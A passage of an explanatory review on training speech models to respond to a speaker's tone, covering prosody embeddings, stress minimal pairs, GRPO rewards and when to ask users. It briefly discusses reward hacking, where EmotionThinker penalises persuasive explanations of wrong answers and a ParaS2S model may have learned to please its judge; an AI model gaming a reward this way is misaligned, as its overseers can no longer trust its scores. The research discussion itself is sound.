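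The first objection is a reason to limit what an assistant may do on the evidence of tone alone. Checking, slowing down and offering a human are reasonable responses to an uncertain inference, but setting a price or denying a service is not. The second objection is harder to address through design, because the company that operates the assistant also decides whose interests it serves. EU rules only partly address this. They forbid employers to monitor workers' voices for anger, but let companies listen for impatience in customers' voices if they tell the customers.

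## Ways to make models use tone

For an assistant to slow down when a customer hesitates, the hesitation has to reach the language model, and the model has to act on it. A cascade fails at the first step, while speech-native models more often fail at the second. Peng and Nuchged found that the cue usually reaches the language model but has too little influence on the answer. Developers can write the tone into the transcript, supply it alongside the transcript, retrain the model to give it more weight, or have the assistant ask the customer what they mean.

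### Writing the cue into the transcript

The easiest remedy, because it doesn't require retraining the language model, is a detector that processes the recording and adds a note to the transcript, such as "stressed: *she*" or "sounds hesitant". Stress marks from a detector brought GPT-4o within about nine points of human listeners on StressTest. Giving a pipeline the correct tone labels also greatly improved its replies in ParaS2S, but those labels came from the benchmark. A real detector would make mistakes, and a text model can't check them against the recording.

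A note is also limited by its vocabulary. If a detector's only labels are happy, sad, angry and neutral, it will probably label a reluctant "yes" neutral. Other sets of labels may group doubt with criticism, or politeness with warmth. A single label for the whole utterance also can't show that the customer's voice wavered on the amount but not on the landlord's name.

A poorly chosen set of labels can even be worse than none. When Yang and colleagues were building their automatic judge, adding an emotion label for the assistant's reply lowered the correlation between the judge's scores and people's from 0.76 to 0.73, whereas adding a free-form description of how the reply sounded raised it slightly. Their explanation is that a good assistant sounds reassuring, apologetic or professional, and none of these is an emotion. The differences are small, and emotion labels probably suit users better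 than assistants, because users do get angry and afraid.

*SpeechSense* (2026) uses finer labels for a speaker's attitude. After training on them, models that received audio reached F1 scores of 53% to 57%, while text versions of Qwen2.5-Omni levelled off at 20% to 22%. The voice evidently carries much of the information about attitude, but even with an F1 score of 57%, a detector would still add many wrong notes to transcripts.

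Another option is to describe the sound and leave the interpretation to the language model. *VowelPrompt* (2026) writes out, for each vowel, how high, loud and long it was, how much its pitch and loudness varied, and whether the pitch rose or fell. Such a description can show where in the sentence the voice changed, which a single label can't. But it makes the input much longer, and text models have probably read few descriptions of a vowel's pitch slope, though they have read many sentences about people sobbing.

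### Feeding prosody beside the text

A system can also pass on the tone as numbers, without putting it into words. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, describe a model called TextPro-SLM that combines an ordinary transcript with a prosody embedding, a vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. It works like this:

1. A modified version of Whisper transcribes the recording.
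2. For each word or piece of a word, the system saves a vector from halfway through the part of Whisper that writes the transcript.
3. It averages these vectors into one, and a projector converts the result into the form the backbone takes in.
4. The backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, receives this one vector followed by the transcript.

Ordinary Whisper has little reason to keep tone in these vectors. Cui and colleagues therefore trained it together with another network that tries to rebuild the sound from the transcript and the vectors. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

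L = L_ASR + λ L_mel

L_ASR is the error in the transcript, L_mel is the error in the rebuilt sound, and λ controls the balance between them and is set to 1. The rebuilt sound can match the original only if the vectors contain information that is missing from the words.

This stage used about 1,000 hours of speech, and training the projector and backbone used another 990. For about 34 of those hours, the task was to name the speaker's emotion. For 295 hours, the speech was synthetic and the target was the original text model's answer to the transcript, as in Ultravox's training.

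TextPro-SLM lost little general ability. On six sets of spoken questions, it scored 0.7 percentage points lower than its backbone did on the written versions, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.1 points. Without the 295 hours of imitation, TextPro-SLM's average accuracy would have been 69.9% instead of 82.5%. On college mathematics, it fell further below its backbone, by 10.9 points, though Qwen2.5-Omni lost 32.6.

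TextPro-SLM also had the best average of the systems compared at identifying emotion, gender, age and accent, at 64.8% against 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Much of that lead came from age. The evidence on emotion is weaker, partly because many of the answers can be inferred from the words. *AzeroS* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two cascades on the same benchmark, AIR-Bench, with results in the first two rows below.

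| System | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whisper's transcript and Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% |
| Whisper's transcript and GPT-4o | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 61.1% |
| TextPro-SLM | 60.5% |
| TextPro-SLM with vectors from ordinary Whisper | 47.3% |
| TextPro-SLM without training on voices | 51.8% |

The model with the prosody embedding scored about ten points higher than a cascade with the same backbone, but GPT-4o did almost as well from the transcript alone. Ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, show that the embedding needs both the sound-reconstruction task and the training on voices.

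Averaging also blurs the position of a pitch peak, so this design seems unsuited to telling "Don't email *Ana* the draft" from "Don't email Ana the *draft*". Cui and colleagues tried a version with one vector for every five pieces of text, which was better at recognising accents (50.2% instead of 45.1%) and slightly worse at recognising emotion. They didn't test either version on stress, and all their voice tests measured how well the model recognised something, not how it replied.

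*ProsodyLM* (2025) keeps finer detail by giving the model prosody tokens for each word. After pretraining on audiobooks, the model was tested on whether it had learned to recognise emphasis. It received a quotation spoken with a particular stress, followed by the start of a sentence that would name the emphasised word. The test measured how much more probability the model gave a word when the speaker had stressed it than when the speaker hadn't. Because the words are the same, any difference must come from the voice. According to *TASTE2* (2026), ProsodyLM shows that models can learn to perceive emotion and contrastive stress from such pretraining alone. But a higher probability doesn't mean that the model would name the right word. DeSTA similarly responded to a rising pitch but still answered "statement".

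### Training on minimal pairs

A model that ignores the voice can do no better than guess on minimal pairs, so training on them rewards models for using the voice.

Yosha and colleagues used this principle to build Stress-17k, a set of about 17,000 synthetic recordings. Given a topic and a sentence type, GPT-4o wrote a sentence whose meaning depends on which word is stressed and explained each meaning. It then shortened the explanations into two answer options. An OpenAI speech synthesiser read the sentence with asterisks around the word to stress, twice for each meaning and in randomly chosen male or female voices. Finally, the researchers used the stress detector WhiStress to check whether the stress had landed on the right word, and only about 4,500 recordings passed.

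The researchers used each recording for four exercises: naming the stressed words, choosing the meaning, explaining the meaning before choosing it, and writing a transcript with the stress marked before choosing. They trained Qwen2-Audio on all the recordings and then on the verified ones. They mixed in ordinary transcription and emotion recognition to preserve its ability to do both.

The resulting model, StresSLM, chose the right meaning for 86.2% of the StressTest recordings, up from 53.2% before training. On the four-speaker set, StressPresso, its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 87.6%. Both sets contain human speech, so what the model learned from synthetic speech carried over. The table shows how parts of the training contributed. The middle four versions in it were trained without transcription or emotion exercises.

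| Version | Right meaning | Naming stressed words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio before training | 53.2% | 33.1 |
| Trained with the encoder frozen | 78.4% | 85.9 |
| Encoder trained too | 83.0% | 89.3 |
| Same, without the naming exercise | 84.4% | 59.9 |
| Same, without the explaining exercise | 78.4% | 90.5 |
| StresSLM | 86.2% | 86.9 |

Most of the improvement came without changing the encoder. Qwen2-Audio's encoder was therefore already passing on enough about stress, and the rest of the model had not learned to use it. The version without the naming exercise was as good as any at choosing the meaning but much worse at naming the stressed word. So a model can use a cue that it can't report, and failure to name the stressed word is weak evidence that the model lost it. (One percentage point in the middle column is about two recordings, so the smaller differences could be chance.)

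StresSLM transcribed speech slightly more accurately than Qwen2-Audio's instruction-following version. Its accuracy at recognising emotion in *Friends* dialogue rose from 26.4% to 57.6%, but its training data included material from that collection, so the gain may not come from learning about stress. Neither test covers general conversation. When asked to explain meanings in its own words, StresSLM averaged 3.70 out of 5 on StressTest, a little below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.83 on StressPresso, well above Gemini's 3.29.

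Stress-17k also contained many pairs of meanings, voices and exercises, so its success doesn't show how much the matched wording mattered. Yang and colleagues tested this more specifically by training the emotion and sarcasm detectors for their judge either on sentences repeated in several tones or on similar data in which every sentence was different. Using repeated sentences helped modestly, raising the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.65 to 0.68 for emotion and from 0.67 to 0.70 for sarcasm.

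### Learning a synthesiser's habits

Synthetic speech is cheap to produce, but a model trained on it may learn how a particular synthesiser stresses words instead of how people do. Turetzky and colleagues used CAST to test whether six speech synthesisers stress the word that the context requires, and the results support this concern. Each sentence has two contexts, and a synthesiser passes only if it stresses the right word in both without also stressing the other candidate.

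| Synthesiser | Best result with context | When told which word to stress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.5% | Not tested |
| HiggsAudio V2 | 2.7% | Not tested |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| Chatterbox | 0% | Not tested |

The sixth system, Kokoro, received no context and so could not pass. Claude Haiku succeeded on the same sentences, which suggests that unclear contexts were not the main problem. If a developer simply has a synthesiser read dialogues aloud, the stress in the resulting training data will often contradict the meaning.

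Marking the word helps, but the two systems tested still stressed it only about half the time. Such failures are consistent with the large number of recordings that didn't pass Yosha and colleagues' check. Errors by the detector may also partly explain the low scores in CAST, because Turetzky and colleagues used WhiStress too. On 50 synthetic recordings, WhiStress's agreement with the majority of three listeners was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The listeners' agreement with one another was about as low, at 0.36.

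Turetzky and colleagues warn that WhiStress may favour loudness over subtler changes in pitch. If so, using it to filter Stress-17k would keep mainly examples with loud, obvious stress, and a model trained on them could miss a speaker who stresses *Ana* by pitch alone. StresSLM's weakest result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. On a larger set of existing recordings, only 52% of the words it named as stressed were labelled as stressed, and its F1 for naming stressed words was 59.1, compared with 86.9 on StressTest.

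Filtering the training recordings probably helped less than one might expect. A model trained on only the verified recordings scored 79.3% on StressTest, and one trained on all of them scored 76.6%, a difference of about six test recordings. Yosha and colleagues caution that their work covers only English and a few speakers.

### Rewarding replies that fit the tone

StresSLM learned to choose between written meanings. To train a model to *reply* well, developers need either examples of good replies in a suitable voice, which are expensive to record, or a way to grade the model's own replies. Yang and colleagues combined the two in the training part of ParaS2S, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

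The researchers first trained Kimi-Audio on up to 100 hours of demonstrations. A text model wrote each reply and chose its style, a synthesiser spoke it, and people selected the expressive recordings. After this training, Kimi-Audio sometimes adapted to the speaker's tone. The researchers then collected 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 spoken prompts, used their judge to grade them, and trained a faster reward model to predict the grades.

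The last stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model gives several replies to the same recording, here eight, and the reward model scores each one. The training signal for a reply is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its score, μ the average for the group and σ the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

| Model | Emotion | Sarcasm | Actors' dialogue | Overall |
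|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.27 | 2.35 |
| After demonstrations | 4.09 | 4.29 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| After GRPO | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

Measuring Kimi-Audio's gain from its starting score exaggerates how much it learned about tone, because even the cascade that received only a transcript scored 3.18 out of 5. By a fairer measure, the trained model closed 78% of the gap between that cascade and the pipeline told the correct tone, which scored 4.73. GRPO also reduced the need for demonstrations. A model trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and then with GRPO beat one trained on all 100 hours without GRPO. With only five hours, GRPO didn't help, because the model produced too few good replies to learn from.

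The model kept most of its general ability after two passes through the demonstrations. After more than ten passes without GRPO, it began giving short answers even to people who had asked for detail.

The reward model and the benchmark's judge share much of their design, so Kimi-Audio may have learned to give answers that this kind of judge scores highly. The benchmark's judge receives the correct tone and the reward model doesn't, which offers some protection against this, and human listeners also preferred the trained versions. But because the judge relies mainly on wording, the gains may not extend to the model's own tone of voice.

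### Why the reward must depend on the voice

A reward model that only reads the transcript would undermine the training. Suppose the assistant gives four replies to someone who is angry about plans for a new mall, two congratulating the speaker and two asking what's wrong. A judge that accounts for the anger might score them 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized scores are −1 for each congratulation and +1 for each question.

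A judge that sees only the words may interpret the mall as good news and score the same replies 5, 5, 1 and 1. The signs are now reversed, and the assistant learns to congratulate angry people. It learns to give the same reply to a happy recording of the same words. In general, if the reward depends only on the transcript and the reply, the same reply scores best however the words are spoken. A model that had begun to respond to tone would lose reward for doing so.

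A judge that is given the recording may still infer the tone from the words, as Yang and colleagues found OpenAI's gpt-audio often did. A developer could check for this by having the judge score the same reply once with each recording of a minimal pair. If the scores don't change when they should, the judge isn't suitable for training models to use tone.

### Rewarding the right emotion and a good explanation

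Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmotionThinker*, also presented at ICLR, used rewards to train Qwen2.5-Omni to name a speaker's emotion and explain what in the voice suggested it. They began with about 500 hours of exercises in hearing prosody, including Stress-17k and recordings whose pitch, speed or loudness they had altered. GRPO followed, with this reward:

R = 0.3 R_format + 1.0 R_answer + 0.5 τ R_reasoning

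R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout, and R_answer is 1 if the model identifies the right emotion. R_reasoning is a reward model's rating of the explanation, from 0.2 to 1. The researchers added R_reasoning only after accuracy reached a threshold, because including it from the start cut final accuracy from 68.9% to 62.8%.

The factor τ guards against reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the task properly, here by writing persuasive explanations of wrong answers. It is 1 when the explanations of correct answers in a group are rated at least as highly, on average, as those of wrong answers. Otherwise it is e raised to the power of the correct answers' average minus the wrong answers' average. If correct answers average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.8, τ is e^−0.2, or about 0.82. The penalty is mild, because the ratings can differ by at most 0.8 and so τ never falls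 below about 0.45. Removing τ lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

| Version | Emotion accuracy | Explanations, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.8% | 2.87 |
| After the prosody exercises | 52.6% | 3.41 |
| Then more worked examples | 53.9% | 3.78 |
| Or GRPO for format and answer only | 62.9% | 3.45 |
| Or GRPO with the full reward | 68.9% | 3.98 |

The exercises raised the model's score for judging pitch from 25.7% to 75.1% and for finding stress from 30.2% to 71.5%, but they raised its accuracy on emotion by less than two points. Hearing that a voice is low and slow is evidently a separate skill from concluding that the speaker is sad. All the later versions of the model had done the exercises, so these figures can't show how much the exercises contributed to the gains from GRPO.

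Some of the improvement reflects familiarity with the data. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 77.7% accuracy, was on a collection that also supplied training material. Accuracy also rose on two collections of acted speech that the model hadn't trained on, from 64.8% to 71.6% and from 52.5% to 74.0%. These gains are better evidence that the improvement generalizes. The model still outputs only a label with an explanation, though, and a customer would rather have the assistant act on their hesitation than describe it.

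### Training on the model's own answers

To train AzeroS, Shao and colleagues give a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, the transcript of a recording with tags such as "gender: male, emotion: happy" and save its response. They then train projectors so that the model gives the same response when it receives the recording instead. The model and the two encoders, one for words and one for voices, stay frozen. The method uses no human demonstrations or rewards.

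In AzeroS's training, unlike Ultravox's, a happy and a sad version of the same sentence can therefore have different targets. But the tags limit what AzeroS can learn. "Cancel it?" and "Cancel it" would still share a target if both were tagged "male" and "neutral".

The method needs a lot of speech but few labels for tone. Shao and colleagues used about 22,400 hours with transcripts and 3,500 with tags, of which only about 68 came from collections labelled for emotion. AzeroS scored 71.5% on AIR-Bench's emotion questions, about 12 points more than the GPT-4o cascade. On VoiceBench, a test of general spoken requests, it scored 73.1, modestly below the 76.1 for a cascade with the same backbone, even though the backbone hadn't changed.

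The method depends on the text model's responses reflecting the tags. When Shao and colleagues instructed the model to chat naturally and briefly, its responses often left out the tagged information, and the trained system became worse at recognising age. They recovered some of the loss by adding examples in which the text model had to describe everything it could "hear". This is awkward for a voice assistant because tactful people often adapt to a sad voice without mentioning it, so the most natural responses may be the least useful for training the projector.

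In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) also use a model as its own teacher, but with a reminder instead of tags. They found that telling Qwen3-Omni to attend to how the user sounds, as well as to the words, improved its replies. On VoxSafeBench, where a child's voice, for example, calls for extra caution, the share of replies that took such cues into account rose from 14.6% to 29.0%. On EchoMind, which tests empathy by varying the delivery of the same words, the average score rose from 3.27 to 4.31 out of 5. The reminder requires no training, but it competes with the developer's other instructions and may have less effect in a long conversation.

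ParaBridge tries to make the effect permanent. The model writes a reply without the reminder. At each word, training moves the probabilities it gave to possible next words towards those it would have given with the reminder. Training on 1,000 recordings raised the VoxSafeBench score without a reminder to 40.3%, and scores on three tests of general ability changed by at most 0.4 points. The EchoMind score rose only to 3.92, so on empathy the trained model still did worse than the original model with a reminder.

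GRPO barely helped in this comparison, reaching 15.7% on VoxSafeBench without the reminder. The researchers had generated the replies used in GRPO training with the reminder in place, and the model improved to 35.5% when the test also included it. The model had learned to follow the reminder better but still needed it. ParaBridge worked much less well on another model, MiMo-Audio, whose score for requests in a child's voice rose only from 1.8% to 3.1%.

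### When to ask the user

No remedy makes tone unambiguous, so an assistant also needs to know when to check. If p is the probability that it has misunderstood, asking is worthwhile when

p × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

A tone detector helps by showing when p is higher than usual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 in every 1,000 people who say "yes" are reluctant, and that a detector flags 12 of them, along with 49 of the 980 who mean it. The table gives the total penalty per 1,000 users, counting each question as 1 and assuming that a question always reveals what the user wants.

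| A wrong guess costs | Never ask | Always ask | Ask if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (switching off the wrong light) | 100 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 20 (cancelling a restaurant table) | 400 | 1,000 | 221 |
| 100 (sending money by mistake) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 861 |

For the restaurant, asking the 61 flagged users adds 61 to the total loss, and the eight reluctant users the detector misses add 160. Tone is most useful here because mistakes are serious enough to matter but not serious enough to justify asking everyone. For the light, the detector isn't worth having. For the money, an assistant that can't detect tone could ask everyone and do almost as well.

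The benefit disappears for people whose ordinary speech sounds hesitant. If the detector flags 30% of those who mean "yes", the restaurant assistant asks 306 questions per 1,000 users, and the total penalty is 466, which is higher than if it never asked.

The wording of the question matters too. "Are you sure?" may just produce another reluctant "yes". "Shall I send it now, or do you want to check the amount first?" makes it easier to say no. Yang and colleagues' model answer to sarcastic praise says the user might not be happy and asks what was missing. That suits a sarcastic user, but a sincere one would have to explain that they meant the compliment. "Is there anything you'd like me to change?" works for both users.
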